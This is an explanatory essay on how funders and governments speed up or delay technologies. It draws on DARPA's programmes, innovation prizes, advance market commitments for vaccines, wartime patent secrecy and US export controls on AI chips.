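ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises three rules that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed in 2008 for when research is likely to solve a social problem. The technology itself must supply most of the causal link between the problem and its solution. People must be able to judge its effects by clear criteria that few dispute. And research should improve an existing standard technical core. Vaccines meet all three rules, since they work even in a badly run health system. Methods for teaching children to read do not, because their results depend so much on the teacher and the school.

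| Mission | Does the device itself do the job? | Clear measure of success? | Working core at the start? | Early buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power | Yes | Cost per watt | Yes | Satellite builders, then homes |
| Light-water reactor | Yes | Cost, but people disputed its safety | Yes | US Navy |
| War on Cancer | For some cancers | Disputed | For some cancers | Hospitals |
| Fifth Generation | No | Speed, which mattered little to users | In part | Almost none |
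| Fusion | Yes | Energy produced | No | None |

The rules fit these cases fairly well. They also explain the differences within cancer research, where researchers had a promising drug to improve for testicular cancer but not for most other cancers. The Fifth Generation project suggests adding to the second rule that the measure must track what users want, because a team can meet an exact target and still build something useless.

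But the rules do not predict how fast a technology will advance, or whether the best version will win. Solar cells arguably met all three in 1954, yet took more than half a century to compete with coal. Much of that delay came from a lack of buyers. The industry grew when it found buyers for its expensive early products, and grew much faster when governments promised to support demand for years. Apollo also had a working core and a clear target, but it ended when its only customer lost interest.

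Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and a working core is easier to recognise after a technology has succeeded. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a first screen within a wider process of choosing technologies, which seems about right.

The rules also leave out how many others are already funding a technology. Technologies that easily meet the rules tend to attract other investors, so a funder's best opportunities are probably technologies that already work but have few customers, like solar panels in the 1980s.

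## What has DARPA brought forward?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research for the American military. Its best-known successes include stealth aircraft and the ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet. DARPA's money probably brought both forward by some years, but neither clearly arrived before a technology that would otherwise have come first.

### How DARPA works

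The American government set up DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The agency has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, of whom there are about 100, come mostly from universities, companies and the military, and each stays for three to five years. A manager picks a problem, chooses teams to work on it, sets milestones, and can change or cancel the teams' contracts.

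The milestones can be specific. DARPA's *Broad-Spectrum Antagonists For Editors* (2024), a call for molecules that block gene editing, divides the work into three ten-month phases. One suggested milestone for the second phase is to make the molecules 50% more potent than in the first. Teams continue only if they meet their targets.

This gives one person far more power than the scoring committees at the National Institutes of Health allow. A manager can back an idea that most reviewers would reject, or fund several teams with rival approaches and then drop the weaker ones. But a programme that needs ten years will probably have several managers, and each may want something different.

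Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that DARPA's model suits only some technologies. Progress in a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. They think the model works best near the bottom of the curve, when the research serves a definite mission and good ideas need help getting from researchers to users. Companies will usually pay to improve a mature technology themselves. A manager can't set milestones for research that has no mission, and Goldstein said in a University of Cambridge press release that there was no evidence the model would work well for science in general.

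### The ARPANET

In the 1960s, computers usually exchanged data over a telephone line, which they tied up for the whole session even though they sent nothing most of the time. Packet switching lets many users share the same lines. The sending computer cuts a message into short blocks, called packets, and labels each with its destination. Small computers along the route store each packet briefly and pass it on.

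Two people invented packet switching independently. Paul Baran, at the American research organisation RAND, wanted a military network that could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), wanted a cheaper way for people to use distant computers. History of Computer Communications' *Donald Davies* reports that Davies worked out the idea in November 1965, about five years after Baran. He later felt lucky not to have read Baran's paper when it came out, because he might have thought the idea was well known and done nothing more.

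DARPA, then called ARPA, adopted packet switching later than either of them. According to *ARPANET, Part 2* (2019), Larry Roberts, who ran the project, still planned in 1967 to connect computers by dialling over the telephone network. At a conference that autumn, Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury told him about packet switching. The British group was then at least a year ahead.

The NPL had only enough money for a small network on its own site. In December 1965, Davies proposed that the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, build a larger prototype, according to *Packet Switching*, a history of Britain's early networks. Senior officials were lukewarm. The Post Office approved an experimental network in 1973 and formally started a trial between London, Manchester and Glasgow in April 1977. The ARPANET had linked four American sites by December 1969.

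British progress therefore suggests that DARPA brought long-distance packet networks forward by up to seven years. This estimate is rough, because the Post Office also had to pay for an expensive upgrade of its telephone exchanges, and another country might have moved faster. France had a packet network running by 1973, but its designers had studied the ARPANET, so their network doesn't show what they would have done without the ARPANET.

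DARPA paid to build the network when telephone companies in both countries doubted that packet switching was worthwhile, but it did not bring the idea itself forward.

DARPA also influenced which kind of network people used. Telephone companies agreed on a packet-switching standard called X.25 in 1976 and built public networks that they ran themselves. DARPA-funded research produced the basic rules of the internet, an open system with many owners, which later displaced those networks. Without DARPA, people might have depended on the telephone companies' networks for much longer. But those networks opened to the public before the internet did, so DARPA did not change which arrived first.

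### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar back to the sender that air defences struggle to find it. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the American programme to the Vietnam War and the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, in which Soviet-made defences shot down many American-made aircraft.

In the mid-1970s DARPA asked companies how small an aircraft's radar reflection would have to be. DARPA credits McDonnell Douglas with the first plausible answer, but the company could not design an aircraft to match it. Lockheed and Northrop both produced designs that did, and DARPA paid them to build models for a test on a radar range. Lockheed won and built two demonstrators, and the first flew in 1977. The attack aircraft that followed, the F-117, entered service in 1983. DARPA had not originally invited Lockheed,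 which paid for its own entry, according to Aeronautics Magazine's *How Lockheed's Skunk Works Built the World's First Stealth Aircraft*.

Lockheed's design relied on Pyotr Ufimtsev's theory of diffraction, which Soviet censors had let him publish in 1962. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains that the theory lets engineers calculate how radar waves scatter from objects with edges and curved surfaces. According to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser*, the Lockheed engineer came across a translation in the mid-1970s and used it to write Echo 1, a program that predicted an aircraft's radar reflection before the aircraft was built. Echo 1 could calculate in only two dimensions, so Lockheed built the aircraft out of flat panels.

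The Soviet Union had the theory first and did not use it. Sandberg uses the term "sleeping beauties" for technologies that go undeveloped for a long time for lack of the right investment, and stealth partly fits the description. Russia's first stealth fighter entered service in 2020, 37 years after the first American stealth aircraft. But this gap is poor evidence of how much time DARPA gained. The Soviet military relied on ground-based air defences, so it needed stealth much less than the Americans did, and the country collapsed in 1991. Designers also needed fast computers to apply the theory, so some of the wait after 1962 was unavoidable.

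A better guide is what other Americans would have done without DARPA. They had studied radar-absorbing materials since the Second World War, and Sandboxx, a military news site, argues that Ufimtsev's work made stealth much more feasible but did not originate it. After 1973 the Air Force had a strong reason to want a stealth aircraft, and two companies had workable designs within about two years of DARPA's first request. If DARPA had done nothing, the Air Force would probably have paid for one eventually. It could plausibly have arrived five or ten years later, but there was no independent rival programme to check this against.

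It is even less likely that stealth changed the order of two technologies, because the radars it was meant to defeat were already in use. The clearest effect was that the United States had stealth aircraft more than thirty years before Russia or China did.

### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who had helped to design the ARPANET and the internet's basic rules, also conceived one of DARPA's most expensive failures. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion. It aimed to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. Congress supported it largely as an answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

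Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid. Better tools for making chips would lead to faster computers, which would run better AI software, which would make machine intelligence possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not fund the programme without specific products, so he added three military applications with deadlines, with mixed results.

| Project | Aim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
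| Battle management | Software to help naval commanders plan | The Navy got two useful systems |
| Pilot's Associate | An AI assistant for fighter pilots | Some useful parts, then cancelled |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | A vehicle that drives itself | Cancelled, though related research continued |
| Expert systems | One general program that could apply experts' rules in any field | The parts never worked together |
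| Computer vision | Software that understands what a camera sees | Could not do so reliably |
| Speech and language | Software that understands speech and text | Met or exceeded its goals |
| Parallel computers | Machines with many processors working at once | Worked, but were very hard to program |

Some parts of the programme were valuable. One piece of software planned the movement of military supplies, and its admirers said its use in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. DARPA also gave university researchers a cheap way to get their own chip designs made. But the machine intelligence that was supposed to combine these parts was never built, and by the end DARPA had quietly switched to building faster computers for scientific calculation.

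Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection". The managers funded each part separately and failed to join them into a system. The AI researchers, for instance, did not make good use of the powerful computers that other teams had built. Kahn wanted to follow whichever research went well, while Cooper wanted to work backwards from the applications. The official plan included both approaches. Both men left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, and the agency had seven directors, one of them acting, during those ten years. The short terms that bring new ideas into DARPA made it very hard to run a long programme with interdependent parts.

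*ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the book, puts more weight on timing and suggests that many of the goals were out of reach in the 1980s. Timing seems to explain better why some parts of the programme worked and others did not. The same agency, with the same turnover and budget cuts, met its goals in speech recognition and missed them in vision, so bad management can't account for the difference. Roland and Shiman accept much of this. They contrast the programme with Apollo, whose engineers already had most of the parts or could soon get them, and mainly had to fit them together. Strategic Computing's engineers still had to invent theirs, and setting a schedule could not guarantee that they would succeed.

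DARPA may also have backed the wrong part of computing. It left networking out of the programme until the late 1980s, and the National Science Foundation took over leadership in that field. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was meanwhile developing the World Wide Web with almost no funding.

### Why lists of successes mislead

Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. That need not be a bad record for an agency that takes big risks, but it makes a list of successes almost useless as evidence. Suppose an agency spends $50 million on each of 100 programmes and 15 succeed. A list of those 15 would suggest that a breakthrough costs $50 million, when the agency spent about $333 million per success. If somebody else would soon have achieved ten of them anyway, the agency spent $1 billion for each of the five that depended on it, which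 could still be worthwhile if one of the five was the internet.

DARPA's directors do not mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's achievements for Congress. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a later director of its computing office tried to cancel the contract. He reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against the agency. The money ran out before Roland and Shiman finished the work.

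The lists also make it hard to learn which parts of the model work, because the failures had powerful managers and milestones too. In *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, Buck (2022) urges new agencies to vary how they run their programmes, at random where possible, and compare the results. Howell and colleagues described their study of Air Force competitions as the first causal analysis of any defence research programme, which would mean that DARPA had gone more than sixty years without one.

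### ARPA-E

The United States copied DARPA's model for energy in 2009, when it began funding ARPA-E within the Department of Energy. In 2017 a National Academies committee reported that about a quarter of ARPA-E's project teams had attracted further funding and about 13% had obtained patents. Without a comparison group, these figures do not show how much of this was due to the agency.

In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared the 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with the rest of a sample of 1,287 young American clean-technology companies. The rest included promising applicants that ARPA-E had turned down and companies funded by another Department of Energy office. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment.

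From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. The rejected applicants and the companies funded by the other office had no such advantage, so it is unlikely that the extra patents came simply from having public money or from being the kind of company that applies.

But ARPA-E may just have picked the more inventive companies. Of those it funded, 56% had already raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for that difference, but not for other things managers noticed in the proposals. Managers may also have encouraged companies to file patents, because the agency likes to count them.

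The ARPA-E companies were not clearly more successful in business than similar companies. After 2010, 52% of them raised venture capital, compared with 40% of companies outside the programmes, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Nor were they clearly more likely to survive, be bought or go public. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Rejected applicants did much worse than either group, so ARPA-E's money may have helped risky companies that would otherwise have struggled.

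ARPA-E lacks DARPA's main advantage at this stage, a military that may buy the result. Goldstein and colleagues suggest adding government purchases and more money for demonstration plants.

ARPA-E directed money towards work that others were neglecting. Nine of its 25 companies worked on energy storage, compared with 6% of all the companies in the study, and only one worked on solar panels. If funding speeds up a technology most when few people are working on it, this choice of fields may matter more than the patents, but nobody has measured whether better batteries arrived sooner as a result.

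### Safe Genes

Safe Genes, like DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, is unusual among the agency's programmes because its main purpose was to protect people from another technology. DARPA (2016) announced Safe Genes four years after scientists developed CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that makes precise cuts in DNA. CRISPR had made *gene drives* much more practical. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. Scientists hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a faulty or malicious one could spread through a whole species.

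DARPA's *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017) announced $65 million over four years for seven teams to find ways to control gene editing, block it with drugs, and remove engineered genes from a population. The last goal was the hardest. Kevin Esvelt, who led one of the teams, told Xconomy that no existing CRISPR system could return a population to its original state in the way DARPA wanted (*With New Program, DARPA To Encourage Safety “Brakes” For Gene Editing*).

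After two years DARPA kept four of the teams. According to DARPA's *Safe Genes Tool Kit Takes Shape* (2019), they had by then found natural proteins that block two families of CRISPR editors, including the first shown to block or reduce editing by Cas12a in human cells, and some small molecules that inhibit Cas9. They had also developed much better tools for detecting unintended edits, and a way to reduce mosquito numbers locally with sterile insects. Esvelt's team, which had proposed a gene drive that runs out after some generations, was not among the four.

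Some of these safeguards probably came sooner because of DARPA's funding, but the field was already active. Other researchers had reported the first CRISPR-blocking proteins in 2013, and some that block Cas9 in 2016, before DARPA chose its teams.

The protection was also incomplete. In 2024 DARPA was still looking for a small set of molecules that could stop nearly all Cas9 and Cas12 editors. By then scientists had found new kinds of editor, such as Fanzor, so DARPA also asked for a method that could produce an inhibitor for a new editor within 24 hours.

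Safe Genes may have put some safeguards ahead of one hazard, gene drives, since nobody had released one into the wild when the programme began. But it also helped scientists develop gene drives. One team set out to build a drive for rodents, and another worked on drives for mosquitoes, because they needed working drives to test how to limit and reverse them. All the experiments took place in contained facilities, but the knowledge will be useful to anyone who wants to build one. Renee Wegrzyn, who managed the programme, saw it as a strength that research meant to prevent misuse was also making gene editing more useful in medicine.

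## Do prizes and purchase promises speed up invention?

Prizes have produced some spectacular demonstrations, and a promise to buy vaccines probably got them to children in poor countries years sooner. There is much less evidence that prizes or purchase promises have sped up invention itself.

### Who pays when research fails?

A funder who gives a grant pays whether or not the research succeeds. With a prize or a purchase promise, inventors spend their own money first and recover it only if they succeed. Robinson, Ritchie and Kenny (2020), in *Aid-Financed Mechanisms for Technology Development*, point out that grant-funded researchers have little reason to finish a product if they will be out of work once it is ready. They add that prizes and purchase promises avoid this problem but shut out organizations that can't afford to lose their money, such as small companies and charities.

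The risk also limits how much effort a prize can attract. If ten equally good teams compete for $10 million, each will win $1 million on average, so a team that cares only about the cash should spend less than that. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, warned Congress in 2004 that prizes "have to be very large" if the goal is risky and expensive, Scientific American reported.

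A prize also needs a target that the sponsor can describe in advance, because entrants must know what counts as winning before they spend anything. But Robinson and colleagues note that nobody can write down everything that matters about a future product, and that entrants have an incentive to cut corners wherever the rules allow. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, adds that loose rules encourage variety but make the results hard to predict, while detailed rules focus the work and discourage unusual ideas.

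Many prizes are never won. A $150,000 challenge to make a viral protein in a particular shape, as a step towards an AIDS vaccine, attracted no viable bids. The sponsor of an unclaimed prize keeps the money, but a funder trying to get a safeguard ready before a hazard arrives may lose years waiting for an entry.

### The longitude prize was mostly a grant programme

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so navigators can work out their longitude if they know both the local time and the time at home. In 1759 the clockmaker John Harrison finished a clock that solved the problem by keeping accurate time on a moving ship.

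Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that the main longitude prize did little. Inventors had thought of using clocks long before 1714 but lacked money for experiments. The Board of Longitude, which judged the entries, turned down more than a hundred poor proposals before it held its first formal meeting, 23 years after the Act. It then gave Harrison a grant and kept supporting him for three decades.

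Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, view the prize more favorably. They collected data on the inventors of these clocks, called marine chronometers, and argue that the prize attracted key inventors, the Board's payments helped them do research, and patents encouraged them to disclose their methods. But in a draft of the study, Nicholas (2015), in *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, reports that the timing of the payments had no systematic effect on how many inventors entered or took out patents. Both findings could be right, since the payments may have kept Harrison working without attracting anyone else.

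The French clockmaker Pierre Le Roy presented a good sea clock in 1766, so the prize and the grants together may have brought the invention forward by less than a decade. The comparison is imperfect, because France offered prizes too and French clockmakers had heard of Harrison's success.

The Board's support also did not put the chronometer ahead of its main rival, measuring the Moon's position against the stars and looking up the time in tables. Miotto and Pascali (2025), in *Solving the longitude puzzle*, report that the major navies quickly adopted this method after the 1750s, although it needed a clear sky. The first large user of chronometers, the East India Company, had equipped its whole fleet by the mid-1790s, about 35 years after Harrison's successful clock, and most other ships did not carry one until the nineteenth century. The delay mattered a great deal if Miotto and Pascali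 are even roughly right that chronometers account for about a fifth of the growth in urban population outside Europe in that century, which they call a very crude estimate.

A modern Longitude Prize, announced in 2014, offered £8 million for a quick, cheap test for bacterial infections, so that doctors would prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics. A test for urinary infections won the prize in 2024.

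### Medals for farm machines

A single famous prize can't show whether prizes work in general. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools, and the Society made 1,986 awards. Its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms.

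From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Brunt and colleagues could therefore compare the years when a type of machine was eligible with the years when it wasn't. This reduces the concern that the Society offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly, because progress in threshing machines, for example, is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance.

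During the rotation, each extra medal on offer was associated with about 8% more patents for that type of machine, and a gold medal with 12–16% more. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. The cash prize was typically only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and inventors seem to have valued the advertising more. Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents.

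Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas also tested whether the prizes merely drew inventors away from other farm machines. Inventors were no more likely to switch fields when a prize was on offer, and patents rose even among people who never entered for a prize. The working paper concludes that redirected effort cannot explain the increase, but the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), says that redirected effort explains part of it.

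Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that inventors may have held back inventions until a competition year, which is a bigger problem for a funder who cares about timing. Suppose inventors normally file 100 plough patents a year, but hold back five in each of the two years before a plough competition, so that they file 95, 95 and then 110. The competition year has 16% more patents than each of the other two, about as large as the gold-medal effect, yet nobody has invented anything extra and some ploughs have arrived later. Waiting risked letting a rival patent first, so delayed filing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the study can't show how much of it was new invention.

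At least one gold medal clearly rewarded work already under way. In 1876 the Society's representative saw an American harvester that could bind cut corn automatically. The Society then offered a medal for such a machine, withheld it in 1877 because no entry worked well enough, and gave it to an improved version of the American machine in 1878. The prize may have hastened the improvement, but not the invention.

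Prizes may do more for inventions that nobody can sell at a profit. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts, found that inventors of commercially valuable items usually patented them and ignored the prizes.

 

The Society's own awards often went to safety devices instead, including an early lifeboat and a brush for cleaning chimneys without children having to climb them. Works in Progress credits the brush with making later child labour laws possible. But sweeps kept using children for decades after George Smart invented the brush in the early 1800s, and Parliament did not pass an effective ban until 1875.

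### Space planes and driverless cars

In 1996 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. The foundation used private donations to buy an insurance policy that would pay the winner, according to the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007).

Scaled Composites, a Californian company, won the Ansari X Prize in October 2004. Kay reports that the company spent about $30 million to win. The 26 teams together spent a little over $60 million according to one Scientific American article, and more than $100 million according to another. Either way, the prize attracted research spending worth several times its own value, presumably because the teams also wanted publicity and future customers.

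That shows more activity, but not an earlier arrival. The X-15, an American government rocket plane, had flown just as high in 1963. The foundation wanted to start an industry that would take ordinary people into space. Virgin Galactic, which licensed the winning technology, hoped to carry passengers within a few years. After two fatal accidents and a long redesign, it flew its first commercial mission in June 2023, almost 19 years after the prize. Blue Origin, which had not competed, flew its first paying passenger in 2021.

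DARPA's driverless-car races produced much faster visible progress.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | First prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | $2 million |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets | 11 | 6 | $2 million |

In 2004 the best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished the course 19 months later, but a long course makes progress look more sudden than it is. If a vehicle has a 10% chance of failing in each mile, its chance of finishing 132 miles is 0.9^132, or about one in a million. If engineers cut the failure rate to 0.5% a mile, the chance rises to 52%. That 20-fold improvement in reliability is impressive, but the vehicle still breaks down about once every 200 miles.

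A taxi service needs to be far more reliable than that. American drivers travel roughly 100 million miles for each road death. Google hired several of the races' leading engineers in 2009. Its project, later called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the first vehicles finished DARPA's course.

The races also built on earlier research. Carnegie Mellon University, whose team won in 2007, had worked on driverless vehicles since the 1980s with DARPA's support. The races probably brought the demonstrations forward by a few years and helped Google find the right people. It is less clear that they brought the taxis forward by as much, because Waymo also needed the large improvements in image recognition that came after 2012, mostly from other research.

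### A promise to buy vaccines

In 2004 the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a vaccine at a set price, to encourage research on diseases that mainly affect poor countries, such as malaria. A larger market can attract drug research, but a company may fear that buyers will force its price down after it has paid for the research. A binding promise to pay a set price reduces that fear.

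The first commitment, made in 2007, was for a vaccine much closer to completion. It targeted pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated that year that these bacteria killed more than 700,000 young children annually in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who helped design the terms, explain them in *Advance Market Commitments*. Companies that joined agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return they received a share of the $1.5 billion as a bonus on their early doses.

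A company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. Donors expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year received 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At a bonus of $3.50 a dose, that covered about 64 million doses, or roughly the first fifth of its ten-year supply. This rule gave companies a reason to build large factories. With a simple bonus per dose, a company with no rival could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

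GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later promised more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine, and by 2018 it reached nearly half of the target children. India, the largest of these countries, did not start until 2017, so the companies' manufacturing capacity was not the only limit on coverage.

Kremer and colleagues estimated the commitment's effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi, which ran the commitment, also helped countries buy the rotavirus vaccine, but without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had grown at the slower rate, about 67 million fewer infants would have received that vaccine.

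This is decent evidence that the commitment sped up supply, though it rests on one pair of vaccines. Companies might have built pneumococcal factories faster anyway, because the vaccine sold for very high prices in rich countries.

The evidence that it sped up development is much weaker. Both companies' vaccines were already in late trials when donors made their pledges, and European regulators approved both in 2009, before Gavi's first order. The promise is more likely to have sped up the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified in 2019. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the money Gavi had held back for later entrants may have encouraged the company. But the Serum Institute also received a lot of push funding, so nobody can tell how much the promise contributed. Kremer and colleagues accept that they don't know when any of the vaccines would have arrived without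 the promise.

Critics also argued that donors paid too much. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, campaigned for a price of $5 per child for all three doses, about half of what Gavi was paying. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, but reply that donors could not have known this in advance and that losing the vaccine would have been far worse than overpaying for it. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. That is a good reason to pay generously when a company might refuse, but it doesn't show that the money led anyone to invent a vaccine sooner.

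### Which delays can each one shorten?

A prize can bring a first demonstration sooner when several teams already have plausible methods and the sponsor can write a clear test. A purchase commitment can speed up the move from a working product to a large supply, as Operation Warp Speed's early orders did for COVID-19 vaccines. There is least evidence on whether either speeds up the stage in between, when engineers turn a demonstration into something people can rely on. Driverless taxis and space tourism were delayed at this stage.

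In theory, a large enough purchase commitment could cover those years and the earlier research. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design depends heavily on how far development has got, so donors could not simply reuse the pneumococcal terms for a vaccine that nobody has yet made. Donors also have political reasons to avoid committing to such a vaccine. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder than those with an early idea, and politicians may have left office by the time an early idea succeeds.

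Grants are more useful when a safeguard still needs years of trial and error, as Harrison's clock did. A funder can also combine grants with a promise to buy the finished product, so that researchers can afford to start and the manufacturer has a reason to build a factory. If the funder offers a prize, the test should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, because a safeguard that works once on a test course may not protect anyone for another 15 years.

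## Do export controls and secrecy delay a technology?

Export controls and secrecy orders can delay a technology for the people they shut out, but the delay is often shorter than one would expect from the rules, because people find other suppliers, rent what they can't buy, or invent a substitute.

Besides delaying a hazardous technology, a restriction acts as an unplanned subsidy for substitutes. Buyers who lose access to a product will pay more for a replacement and may accept a worse one, as the American army did when it lost its supply of quinine.

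### Encryption and satellites

For much of the 1990s, the American government generally let companies export encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying possible values. Sandberg thinks the controls largely failed because algorithms and code were easy to copy and trade over the internet was growing. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it in Europe. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

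The controls slowed the everyday use of strong encryption because companies shipped weak versions of products such as web browsers. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, which attackers could break. Encryption is mostly a protective technology, so the controls probably delayed protection more than they delayed any hazard.

American export controls on satellites sent business to Europe, but it is hard to tell whether they slowed Chinese rocketry. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, after American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. A European manufacturer then began selling satellites without controlled American parts, which China could launch on its own rockets. American companies lost market share, though a slump in demand explains some of the loss. By 2007 China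 was building communications satellites for export. Congress let the government relax the rules in 2013.

### Secret patents

Governments can also try to delay a technology by hiding it. In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order applicants to keep an invention secret, and violators later faced up to two years in prison. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) counts more than 11,000 of these orders during the Second World War, about one for every 25 applications. In the broad field that included radar, the orders covered roughly a quarter to a third of applications from 1942 to 1944.

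Secret inventions were more important than average, so comparing them directly with other inventions would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checked whether the patents kept secret longer fared worse in that comparison.

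The effect of secrecy was worse for companies that did not work for the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came from patents that other inventors filed three to four years afterwards, then faded. Gross calls this a missing generation of follow-on invention. Other people still built on the secret ideas, but they started later.

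Companies with a high share of secret patent applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government contract. Driving companies out of a field could be useful if the field is hazardous, but a secrecy order on a safeguard would drive them away from safety work in the same way.

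Secrecy kept the inventions out of print. New technical words from secret patents became common in books only after 1945. But Gross's evidence can't show whether enemy engineers made the same inventions themselves, and Germany had its own radar. He found no drop in citations for the government's own contractors, who could get permission to share secret work. A government can therefore hide a technology from outsiders without slowing its own programme much. The hazard would then arrive at about the same time, and outsiders would have less chance to prepare.

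### The American controls on AI chips

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful of these chips and the machines used to make advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the American lead and slowing China's development of competitive chips and AI. The government has changed the rules many times since 2022.

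| Date | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and advanced chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the rules |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more machines |
| January 2025 | Sets up worldwide licensing, which the next administration scraps in May |
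| April–August 2025 | Halts sales of Nvidia's weaker H20, then allows them for 15% of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Opens the way for sales of the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts sales to foreign data centres that Chinese companies might use |

A company can work around a rule that sets an exact limit, as Nvidia did with its modified chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and the 2022 export rule applied only to powerful chips that did so above a set speed. Nvidia cut that speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower chips as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train one of its models.

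In 2023 the Bureau switched to a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so it scores about 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,400.

The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case approval for chips that score below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory speed. That includes the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Just over three years after restricting the H100, the government was willing to consider letting China buy a better chip, though by then Nvidia had newer ones for customers elsewhere. The rule also caps a seller's shipments of each product to China at half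 of what it ships to American customers.

Few H200s had gone to China by July 2026, when an American official told Congress of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China may not have wanted many, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that it had warned its companies against buying American chips.

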